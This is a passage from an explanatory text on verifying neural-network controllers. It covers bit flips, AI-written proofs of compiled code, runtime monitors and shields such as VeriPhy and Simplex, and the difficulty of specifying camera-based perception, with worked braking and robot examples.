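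The light switch has no neural network and no deadline, and its theorem again allows the device to stay idle. But its proof leaves no interface where two teams might have made different assumptions. The proof includes the processor's design, so the compiler's correctness no longer depends on the chip matching its instruction manual. The remaining assumptions are about the tools that turn the design into a circuit and the physics of that circuit.

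Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, took a similar route in five weeks, working alone with AI agents on consumer subscriptions. The work produced a verified compiler for a small language, a program that switches between tasks, and a RISC-V processor that Hickey submitted for manufacture.

Some steps in this chain have stronger guarantees than others. The proof assistant Lean checked the step from the specification to the generated parts of the hardware design. For the later steps, down to the list of logic gates, Hickey used solvers that compare two circuits, because no general tool could import the usual hardware language into Lean. In the design as first submitted, only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from a generator checked in Lean, and AI agents wrote the code for the rest. Nobody has tested a physical chip yet, since the manufacturer expects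 to deliver it in May 2027.

Hickey specializes in formal methods, so the five weeks do not indicate how long another engineer would need. Lean rejects incorrect proofs, so none entered the record, but the design errors caught during the project are numbered up to 256 in its log. They included claims with the wrong scope and theorem statements that did not mean what they seemed to mean.

### Bit flips

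All these theorems assume that a stored number stays the same until the program overwrites it. A charged particle passing through a memory chip, a failing memory cell or an unstable supply voltage can break this assumption by flipping a bit.

The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit flips. In the robot's network, the weight on p in the first unit is 1, which a signed 8-bit word with 4 fractional bits stores as 00010000. If the bit worth 2 flips, the weight becomes 3. A robot 1 metre from the wall then commands 3 metres per second and would cover 1.5 metres before its next decision. Flipping the bit worth 4 is worse, while the other six flips change the speed but never take the robot past the wall. In single precision, only one of the weight's 32 possible flips is dangerous, the one that turns the weight into infinity.

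Larger networks have many such bits. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) examined 19 image classifiers and found that most had at least one parameter in which a single well-chosen bit flip reduced accuracy by more than 90 per cent. They estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the parameters each contained a bit whose flip alone could reduce accuracy by more than 10 per cent. These figures are for the worst bit in each parameter, which an attacker would target, whereas a random flip usually hits a less important bit.

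Error-correcting memory is the standard defence against bit flips. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which allows it to correct any single flip and detect any two. Many cheap microcontrollers lack this memory, but because a network's weights never change after installation, the device can at least compare them with a stored checksum at regular intervals. Neither measure catches errors inside the arithmetic unit. To detect those, safety-critical chips run the same instructions on two cores in lockstep and compare the results. A particle is very unlikely to flip the same bit in both cores at once, whereas Ariane 5's twin units failed together because they shared a software fault.

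A prominent case of possible data corruption in conventional avionics occurred in 2025. On 30 October, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots, and several people on board needed hospital treatment. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The European regulator named a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons as a possible contributing factor in the pitch-down and ordered action before further flights. About 6,000 aircraft were affected. Most needed only an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours to install.

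No neural network was involved, and the computer had passed one of the strictest certification processes in engineering. On most aircraft, the remedy changed the software but not the hardware. The radiation also stayed the same, which suggests that the effect of a corrupted value depended on how the software handled it. A proof that assumes perfect memory cannot distinguish the two software versions. To tell them apart, an engineer would have to add the fault to the model, for instance by letting one bit change in each cycle, and prove that the program detects the fault or stays safe regardless.

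### Proofs that AI writes

Until recently, proofs like seL4's took so much work that only a few landmark programs had them. AI systems are changing that, and most of the new proofs are about compiled code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a joint project with the company Theorem, is the largest example. Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project started from 239 existing test programs, each of which feeds random data to part of a library. The proofs show that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

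RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Errors in Software") reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs, typically 600,000 lines each. While writing them, it found bugs that years of random testing had missed. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude also repaired faulty libraries and proved the repaired versions correct. The results apply to single-threaded RISC-V programs that contain all their own library code and run on a model of Linux.

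In November 2026, a Google DeepMind team proved that the compiled Arm code of Signal's encryption library meets its specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The proof covers a single program, but the property is much stronger than not crashing.

| Program | What the proof covers | Property | Lines of proof |
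|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | The kernel does only what its specification allows | 200,000 |
| xv6 | 8,725 machine instructions | The kernel stays intact, and certain commands print only the right text | 1.6 million |
| 123 libraries | 239 compiled test programs | No crash, memory error or failed assertion on inputs under 64 megabytes | about 180 million |
| Signal's encryption library | Compiled Arm code | The code matches its specification | about 6.5 million |

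The AI-written proofs are very long. The one for xv6 has about 240 lines per line of source code, compared with 23 for seL4's. Nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model tries again. People still have to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

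Proving properties of a controller's binary avoids several problems. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete Linux program for ordinary PC processors and gives the smaller trusted base as a reason for working at this level. The binary of such a program includes the standard C library, so it contains the exact version of any maths function the program calls. The compiler has also already chosen the order of every sum and which operations to fuse.

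The no-crash property is weak for a robot, because a control program that always commanded 4 metres per second would satisfy it. But the property also rules out failed assertions, so if an engineer writes p − Tv ≥ 0 as an assertion in the program, the same kind of proof covers that condition about the wall, including the effects of rounding. For a network with thousands of weights, someone or something would still have to supply the mathematical argument that bounds the output, such as Murray's rounding term or a set of intervals. Dozens of AI agents can write a long proof quickly, but the statement they are given must be true and have enough slack for a proof to go through.

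AI can also look for bugs without proving anything, which takes less work. Help Net Security describes a test in which Claude searched for 21 known logic errors, where a program violates a rule its developers had in mind. It found 11 from the source code alone and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule. Elsewhere, it found unknown bugs, including one in Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's firmware before letting it run. That flaw could have let unchecked firmware through during an update. On a device with the flaw, an attacker could replace a fully verified controller with another program.

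## Monitors that override an unverified controller

Every method described so far requires the network to be safe in every state it may encounter. Many trained networks are not, including six of the eight collision-avoidance networks discussed earlier. Engineers can still use such a network through runtime assurance, in which the network only proposes actions. A small verified program, the monitor, checks each proposal, and a simple safe controller takes over when the check fails.

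The proof then covers the monitor and the safe controller, so the network can be any size, and retraining it does not require a new proof.

### Simplex and shielding

The classic design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system was running. It combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. The safe controller does not have to do the same job as the high-performance one, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes. For example, a car's safe controller may only be able to brake.

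Shielding is a closely related method from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. A shield gives a set of allowed actions for each state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the shield to change an action only when necessary, so it leaves the network's choice unaltered if that choice is in the set. A proved control envelope can serve as such a set.

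When a Simplex monitor rejects an action, it hands control to the fallback. A shield can instead choose the allowed action that the network scores highest. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) consider this less conservative for networks that rate several actions. A shield can also operate during training, so that the network never takes a forbidden action.

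Some shields only limit the probability of an accident. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user sets a risk threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001, and the shield uses it to decide which actions to block.

### Braking in time

The monitor has to intervene while the fallback can still keep the system safe. For example, suppose a vehicle travelling at v = 20 metres per second must stop before a fixed point. It can brake at B = 5 metres per second squared or accelerate at A = 2, and it makes a new decision every T = 0.5 seconds.

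Full braking from this speed takes v²/(2B) = 40 metres. If the stopping point is 50 metres away, the vehicle can still stop in time, so a monitor that checks only the current state might let the network accelerate. Half a second later the vehicle has covered 10.25 metres and is travelling at 21 metres per second. It now needs 44.1 metres to stop but has only 39.75.

A correct monitor checks whether the vehicle could still brake after carrying out the proposed action for a full cycle. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the condition for a train. With s for the remaining distance, the vehicle may accelerate only if

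vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ s.

Here the left side is 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres. At 60 metres the monitor lets the network accelerate, and at 50 metres the monitor brakes.

The proof uses the invariant v²/(2B) ≤ s, which means the vehicle can still stop. Accelerating preserves the invariant whenever the check succeeds. Braking always preserves it, because each metre travelled under full braking shortens the braking distance by one metre. In general, the fallback must pass the monitor's check in every state that satisfies the invariant. Otherwise the system could reach a state where the monitor rejects the network's action and has nothing safe to replace it with.

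If no such formula is available, a monitor can run a reachability analysis in every cycle, but the analysis has to finish before the next decision.

### The monitor runs on a computer too

The braking check is a formula about real numbers, so it has its own implementation gap. Suppose the device computes it in signed 16-bit words with 8 fractional bits. The square of 21 is 441, which is outside that format's range of about ±128. If the result wraps around, the device stores −71 and computes a braking distance of −7.1 metres. The left side of the check becomes 3.15 metres, and the monitor lets a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second accelerate when it is 4 metres from the stopping point.

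This gap is much easier to close than a network's, because the monitor evaluates one short formula instead of thousands of multiplications.

### VeriPhy, from model to machine code

VeriPhy, which Bohrer and colleagues presented in 2018, was the first automatic pipeline from a verified model of a cyber-physical system to a verified executable. Their example is a robot with top speed V driving towards a wall at distance p.

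The engineer starts with a model of the robot in differential dynamic logic and proves its control envelope safe in KeYmaera X. ModelPlex then derives a check on each proposed speed v⁺:

(p ≥ TV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

This is the older, stricter rule from the opening example. The check also requires the controller to reset the cycle's clock.

VeriPhy puts this check into a loop called a sandbox. The sandbox gets a speed from the untrusted controller, replaces it with zero if the check fails, and sends the result to the motors. It then reads the sensors and checks whether the robot's surroundings still match the model. VeriPhy automatically proves that the sandbox is safe with any controller, using the same logic as the original model.

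KeYmaera X cannot reason about machine arithmetic, so it exports the proof for use in a different tool. A checker that Bohrer and colleagues verified in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL then rechecks every step. Such proofs have around 200,000 steps, and checking the one for the robot takes 6.5 seconds.

VeriPhy then replaces each real number with a pair of 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound. A sum or product too large for 32 bits becomes infinity instead of wrapping around. A comparison can be true, false or unknown. For example, if p lies between 54,990 and 55,010 micrometres, "p ≥ 55,000" is unknown. The sandbox treats unknown as a failure and stops the robot. Bohrer and colleagues proved that whenever the interval version of a formula is true, the real-number version is too. With this arithmetic, the overflow in the braking example would have made the check fail, and the vehicle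 would have braked.

Finally, the verified compiler CakeML translates the sandbox into machine code for ARM or x64 processors. The resulting theorem is that the robot has not hit the wall as long as the executable has reported no mismatch with the model and has not run out of memory.

The theorem also depends on unproved components, including the solver for real arithmetic, a hand translation between two proof assistants, and the drivers for the sensors and motors. The untrusted controller must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory. A verified kernel such as seL4 could enforce this.

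### When the world stops matching the model

The check on the proposed speed is a controller monitor, which tests whether the model permits an action. The check after each sensor reading is a plant monitor, which tests whether the physical world still behaves as the proof assumes. For the robot, the plant monitor requires

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T and p⁺ ≥ v(T − t⁺),

where t⁺ is the time since the last decision and p⁺ the new distance. The second part means that the robot has room to continue at its current speed until the cycle ends. At 25 centimetres per second, with T = 220 milliseconds and a reading after 200, it needs 0.5 centimetres. The first part fails if the cycle takes too long, so the monitor detects missed deadlines, but only after the robot has driven for longer than planned.

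This plant monitor does not require the robot to follow the differential equation exactly, since real sensor readings would never match it. If an obstacle jumps from 60 to 30 centimetres away, that violates the equation but still satisfies the condition the monitor checks, and the safety proof still holds.

If the controller's action fails the controller monitor's check, VeriPhy's sandbox switches to a provably safe fallback. A failed plant monitor check means that an assumption of the proof is false, so the guarantee holds only up to the moment of detection. The sandbox then exits and hands control to unverified recovery code.

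The braking vehicle shows why no stronger guarantee is possible. Suppose it has accelerated to 21 metres per second with 44.1 metres left, which the monitor permits, but the road is wet, so the brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared instead of 5. After half a second of braking, it is travelling at 19 metres per second with 34.1 metres left. According to the model, it needs 36.1 metres to stop, so the plant monitor fires. The vehicle is already braking as hard as it can, so it still ends up 11 metres past the stopping point.

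### How often the monitors fired

Bohrer and colleagues tested VeriPhy on a small Raspberry Pi robot with a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 centimetres per second. They tested a correct controller and a deliberately faulty one that sped up to the maximum near the obstacle. The controller monitor detected this and engaged the fallback about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The limited precision of 32-bit integers caused no problems, since the largest distance needed only 20 bits.

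The plant monitor fired in simulations with large sensor disturbances or a maliciously moving obstacle. Bohrer and colleagues write that stopping the simulated robot at that point kept it safe, although they mention a collision caused by the environment in the caption of their plot.

The 2018 paper plots individual runs and gives no failure rates. A follow-up, *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019), reports failure rates. It applies VeriPhy to a simulated car that had to follow a curved path within 1 metre and keep to speed limits, and compares several automatic controllers with amateur human drivers. The table includes the slowest and fastest settings of a controller that steers in proportion to the car's deviation from the path.

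| Course and driver | Average speed (m/s) | Controller monitor failed | Plant monitor failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns, slow setting | 6.3 | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Medium turns, fast setting | 12.6 | 0.2% | 14% |
| Medium turns, human | 9.9 | 1.1% | 41% |
| Tight turns, slow setting | 4.0 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Tight turns, fast setting | 4.7 | 4.7% | 11% |
| Tight turns, human | 9.7 | 3.6% | 21% |
| Wide, fast curves, slow setting | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
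| Wide, fast curves, fast setting | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide, fast curves, human | 28.9 | 0.3% | 48% |

The car never violated its safety requirement, but on the fast course the plant monitor's check failed two thirds of the time, so the proof guaranteed safety for only about a third of the drive. The check failed mainly because the simulator's physics are more complicated than the model's, and the difference matters more at high speed. The controllers themselves rarely proposed a forbidden action.

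### Newer monitor generators

Two recent projects also generate monitors with proofs, covering different layers. One of them, *HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2025), starts from a formula over real numbers and produces code in double-precision floating point. Its main example is a monitor for a moving robot. The proof, written in Coq, a proof assistant, includes an analysis of how far the floating-point result can differ from the exact real-number result. HELIX stops at LLVM IR, an intermediate language that many compilers use, and leaves the translation to machine code to other projects.

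NASA engineers use Copilot, a language for writing monitors, on experimental drones and rovers, and Copilot generates C code from each monitor's specification. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C program raises the same alarms as the specification on every input. The project took just under a year, far less time than building a verified compiler takes. While testing the tool, the team found several bugs in Copilot. In one, the C code for the function that returns a number's sign gave 1 for zero, but the specification gave 0.

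NASA's Langley Research Center flew its drones with monitors that this tool had checked. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The evidence that they used limited time and memory came from tests and measurements.

The tool treats floating-point operations as symbols with no meaning. It proves that the C program performs the same operations in the same order as the specification, but not that their rounding is harmless. A monitor with the 3.15-metre error could therefore pass if its specification contained the same fixed-point mistake. The tool's proofs also depend on the C compiler Clang being correct, and they cover only unoptimised code, though users may later compile the program with optimisation.

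### Switching back and forth

A monitor that repeatedly takes and returns control can make a system jerk. Suppose the braking vehicle is 54 metres from the stopping point, travelling at 20 metres per second, and the network always commands acceleration. The monitor brakes at full force for half a second. The vehicle is then slow enough to pass the check, so it accelerates for half a second, and then the monitor brakes at full force again. Every step is safe, but the jerking could harm a passenger or a load, and in an aircraft an abrupt change of control can be dangerous in itself.

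One remedy is to blend the two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, continuously predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now. Let h be the smallest safety margin along that predicted path. The jet then receives the command

(1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh),

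where β sets how sharply the system intervenes. With β = 1, the backup has 5 per cent of the control at h = 3 and 61 per cent at h = 0.5. At h = 0 it has all of it.

A human pilot flew a jet through 14 test scenarios over five flights and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 as successes. The jet stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of the forbidden airspace, but the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the jet's controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the model. The model also represents the jet as a single point and omits wind.

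Blending did not entirely remove the switching problem. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. Giving the backup a larger share of control would have reduced the motion, but the designers wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

An F-16 cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The turn takes the aircraft away from the forbidden airspace, and holding altitude keeps it between the floor and ceiling. The manoeuvre might not avoid another aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues leave an evasive manoeuvre for that case to future work.

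For other systems, even a simple backup may be hard to find. Withholding a dose of vancomycin protects a patient's kidneys but may leave an infection untreated. Prebet and colleagues therefore recommend verifying the network itself when no backup is obvious. Verification is more work, and it fails if the network is unsafe anywhere, but a verified network never needs overriding.

### The cost of caution

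Monitors designed for the worst case can make a system slow or useless. If a vehicle's brakes might deliver anything from 4 to 5 metres per second squared, the monitor must use 4. It then permits acceleration only with at least 65.4 metres of clear distance ahead, compared with 54.35 metres if the brakes always delivered 5.

Feng and colleagues reduce this excess caution with a shield that learns while the system runs. It starts with cautious bounds on unknown quantities and tightens them as measurements arrive. For example, once measurements show that the brakes deliver at least 4.8 m/s², a distance of 56.2 metres is enough. An engineer proves in advance that the control rule is safe for any correct bounds, and that the method for computing the bounds is statistically sound.

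They trained controllers without a shield, with this adaptive shield, and with a fixed one. A higher score means better performance.

| Task | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive | Score, fixed | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
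| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes during or after training. The fixed shield reduced the score by at least a third on every task and prevented the robot from learning to cross the river. The adaptive shield recovered much of the lost score, and almost all of it for the aircraft.

The guarantee becomes probabilistic because the measurements are noisy. Feng and colleagues allowed a failure probability of one in ten million per training run of up to 100 steps for most tasks. That figure depends on the sensor noise following the distribution the engineer specified.

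### Wrong measurements

A monitor can only check the numbers it receives. The laser sensor on the VeriPhy robot was off by up to 3 centimetres and detected about 94 per cent of obstacles. If the sensor misses a wall and reports 2 metres of free space, the controller monitor permits full speed. The plant monitor does not catch the error, because it only checks that the reported distance is large enough, and 2 metres is.

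Small errors are easier to handle. An engineer can subtract the largest possible error from every reading, as in the VeriPhy robot, which used a margin of about 3 centimetres. VeriPhy's intervals could represent the uncertainty directly, but the 2018 version treats each reading as an interval of width zero, so the proof assumes perfect sensors. The proof for the simulated car also assumes perfect sensors.

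Detecting an obstacle that the learned component missed requires a second source of information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception by pairing learned software with a simpler safety component that cooperates with it. A second copy of the learned component would not be enough, because both copies could fail together, as Ariane 5's twin units did. Components that use different sensors or algorithms are less likely to fail together. The robot's second source could be a bumper switch that cuts the motor on contact. The switch acts too late to satisfy p > 0, but it may still prevent damage at 25 centimetres per second.

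## What the formal specification leaves out

A program can meet its specification exactly and still cause an accident. Ariane 5's navigation unit shut down in flight because its specification required it to. The robot's requirement, p ≥ 0, concerns only the wall, so a robot that always satisfies it can still run over a cat in the corridor. Such faults lie above every layer discussed so far. The specification either omits part of what people wanted or relies on a wrong description of the world.

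### A pedestrian as a condition on pixels

Any driver understands the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian ahead", but a verifier needs it in the form "for every input x, if P(x) holds then Q(f(x)) holds", where x is an image and f is the network. Q is easy to write, since the output has to be "stop". P would have to be a formula that picks out the images that show a pedestrian from all possible images. Nobody knows how to write that formula, and a car that had it could detect pedestrians without a network.

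ACAS Xu avoids the problem because each of its inputs is a distance, an angle or a speed. With a camera, each input is the brightness of one pixel. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) discusses the phrase "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Such images also depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

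Researchers therefore verify a substitute property, most commonly robustness near known images. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a network only has to behave well on inputs it will actually receive, but the set of those inputs has no mathematical definition, so a specification approximates it with a small region around each training image.

The regions that a robustness proof covers are tiny compared with ordinary variation in images. If a white stripe moves one pixel to the side, some pixels change from black to white, but the proof might allow each pixel to change by only a tenth of that amount. A photograph taken a moment later can therefore lie outside every region the proof covers.

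### A network in place of the camera

A closed-loop proof has to cover every image the camera might deliver while the system runs. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) handled this by training a second network to imitate the camera. Their test case was a small aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. The control network takes an image from a camera on the wing, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and estimates the aircraft's sideways position p and heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

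The imitation camera is the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers, which represent everything else that can change the image, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Connecting the generator's output to the control network's input produces a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which existing verifiers can handle.

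Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the set of cells it could occupy shrinks to a small area around the centreline within 16 seconds. The set then stops changing, so the result holds indefinitely. For some starting states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, they could not rule out that it leaves the runway before reaching that area.

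Cai and colleagues later tightened the analysis by treating the generator, the controller and the aircraft's motion together, which cut the final set from 661 cells to 240. (In their rerun, the older method took 22 seconds to settle instead of 16.)

The guarantee covers only the images the generator can produce. Its training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator produced flawed images near the ends of the original range. To check coverage, they searched for the closest image the generator could produce to each training image. In the same check, another generator they had trained seemed to produce only the stretches of runway between dashes. A proof using that generator could also have succeeded while omitting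 much of what the camera records.

### Emergency braking through a simulated camera

The same approach now works for a harder task, in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. Twenty times a second, a network uses a 32-by-32 image to estimate the distance to the obstacle. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, combined forward reachability from the start with backward reachability from the crash. The table compares their results with those of Cai and colleagues on a grid of 10,000 starting cells.

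| Camera model | Analysis | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | 2024 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | 2026 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | 2026 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells result from the car's limited braking rather than from the network. Even at its strongest braking, about 7.9 metres per second squared, the car cannot stop in time from roughly 31 per cent of the grid.

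The "world model" in the last row is also an image generator, but its extra inputs are physical conditions such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions that a person can name. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the model's 1,825 unresolved cells.

The greyscale verification gives a definite result for every cell, but it relies on a GAN that imitates the camera poorly. The GAN's images have a structural similarity score of 0.449 against the simulator's real frames, where identical images score 1. They have about the right brightness but lose the structure of the scene. The colour world model scores 0.823 and has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the colour GAN.

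The more accurate perception network was also harder to verify. Within about 10 GPU-hours, the analysis proved 120 cells safe for a small network that misjudged distance by 0.38 metres on average, but only 10 for a larger network with an average error of 0.17 metres. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their image generator to the camera it replaces, and all their images came from a simulator.

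### Known shapes and measured errors

For some objects, geometry can replace the learned generator. The exact shape of a stop sign is known, and a simple camera projects a point at sideways offset X and distance Z to position F·X/Z on its sensor, where F is the focal length. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide is 30 pixels wide in the image at 20 metres and 60 pixels wide at 10 metres.

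*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) builds a network-like camera model from such formulas without training. It then uses the model to train a second network that estimates the camera's position and orientation relative to the sign, with a proven limit on the error. The limit applies only when the whole sign is in view, views that look the same come from nearly the same position, and the real black-and-white image differs from the computed one by no more than a set amount.

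This suits runway markings well but does not help with pedestrians, who have no fixed shape. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) identified the lack of a mathematical link between an aircraft's position and its camera image as a central obstacle to verifying automatic landing.

Engineers can bound the perception network's error statistically, without a model of the camera. They drive the system many times, record how far the network's estimates were off, and use those records to set the error range assumed in the controller's proof. Conformal prediction is a standard way to choose the range. With 99 recorded errors, the bound is the 95th smallest. A new error stays within that bound with a probability of at least 95 per cent, provided it comes from the same source as the recorded ones.

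A run consists of many estimates, so bounding each one separately takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent sure of 100 consecutive estimates, each needs 99.95 per cent confidence, which takes at least 1,999 recorded runs, and the resulting ranges are wide. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, narrow them by using different ranges in different states, since a camera may blur only at high speed. They then run an ordinary reachability analysis with those ranges. They tested the method on a simple simulated car with a camera and on a tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner.

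Such a guarantee holds on average over runs like the recorded ones. At 95 per cent, one run in twenty may leave the computed sets. If the engineers recorded only on dry days, the figure does not apply in rain.

### Metres outside, scaled numbers inside

Even a network that doesn't use a camera rarely receives the quantities people reason about. Networks train best on input values of similar size, so programmers rescale the inputs first. Someone then has to translate between a specification in metres and a verifier's query about rescaled numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call the lack of a reliable method for this translation the embedding gap.

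Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, give an example. A car drives along a road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind, and its sensor can be off by 0.25 metres. A network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous one y, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. By induction, the car stays on the road forever if

|f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

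The number 3.25 is half the road's width plus the sensor error. The network receives x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (y + 4)/8, so a verifier has to search for values of x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 where the output plus 16x₀ − 8x₁ is at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. A road engineer could not tell whether those numbers are right. If the training code had divided by 10 instead of 8, the verifier would still return an answer, but it would not apply to the real car.

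Vehicle is a specification language that automates the translation. The engineer writes the property once, in metres, and includes the rescaling rule. The compiler produces the verifier's queries, a training objective that penalises violations, and a statement that a proof assistant can use in the proof about the whole car. It converts any counterexample back into metres. It also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof about the whole car stops working if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

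Categorical inputs are also difficult to specify. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that means "no" at one end of the scale and "yes" at the other. Restricting the verifier to the two end values takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs, so people usually allow every value in between as well. The verifier may then report a violation at 0.97, which is neither "yes" nor "no".

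In 2024 Vehicle could export its results only to the proof assistant Agda. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extended it to three more and proved the crosswind car safe in all four. Daggitt and colleagues note that Teuber and colleagues had joined their network proofs to their KeYmaera X proofs by hand, on paper, which leaves room for a mismatch.

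Vehicle, a specification language, still treats the network as a function on real numbers, and the proof assistant has to accept the verifier's answer without checking it. Vehicle is also hard to apply to vision, because nobody knows what specification to write.

### Highway driving, proved and simulated

When every input is a position or a speed, the remaining risk is that the model of the world is wrong. A 2025 study by Prebet and colleagues shows how this happens even in a simple setting. The ABZ conference on formal methods had published a challenge with a written specification, a driving simulator called highway-env and trained networks. In it, a car on a single-lane highway chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating, and must not hit its neighbours.

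Prebet and colleagues modelled the car and one neighbour in differential dynamic logic. The neighbour may change its acceleration at any moment, to anything its engine and brakes allow. The controlled car decides at least every T seconds and can rely only on a braking power b, which may be weaker than the neighbour's strongest braking B. Following another car is safe if both could brake to a stop and still be a car's length L apart:

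x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2B),

where x and v are the position and speed of the controlled car and x′ and v′ those of the car in front. Any acceleration a that does not bring the car to a halt within the cycle needs extra room for one cycle of driving:

(a/b + 1)·(aT²/2 + vT).

If both cars drive at 30 metres per second, with b = 4, B = 5, L = 5 and T = 1, their positions must be more than 27.5 metres apart for braking to be safe, 57.5 metres for keeping speed, and 100.6 metres for accelerating at 5 metres per second squared. KeYmaera X proved that a controller that follows this rule never causes a collision, however long the trip. A mirrored rule covers a faster car approaching from behind.

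The first mismatch, over the meaning of "brake", appeared before any verification. In the specification, "brake" means slowing down, but in the supplied networks it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. Prebet and colleagues instead trained their own network, whose actions matched the specification.

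They then checked the network against the proved rule. The verifier listed 14,917 regions of inputs where the network chose an unsafe action. Starting the simulator from one point in each region produced 538 crashes when the front car drove as usual and 3,593 when it braked hard. Braking in time would have avoided all 538 crashes that happened when the front car drove as usual.

They also tested 1,000 runs in which the front car braked hard, each starting from a state where a crash was still avoidable. The network alone crashed in 99.6 per cent of them. Adding either a monitor or a shield prevented every crash and raised the average score from 5.4 to 16.5.

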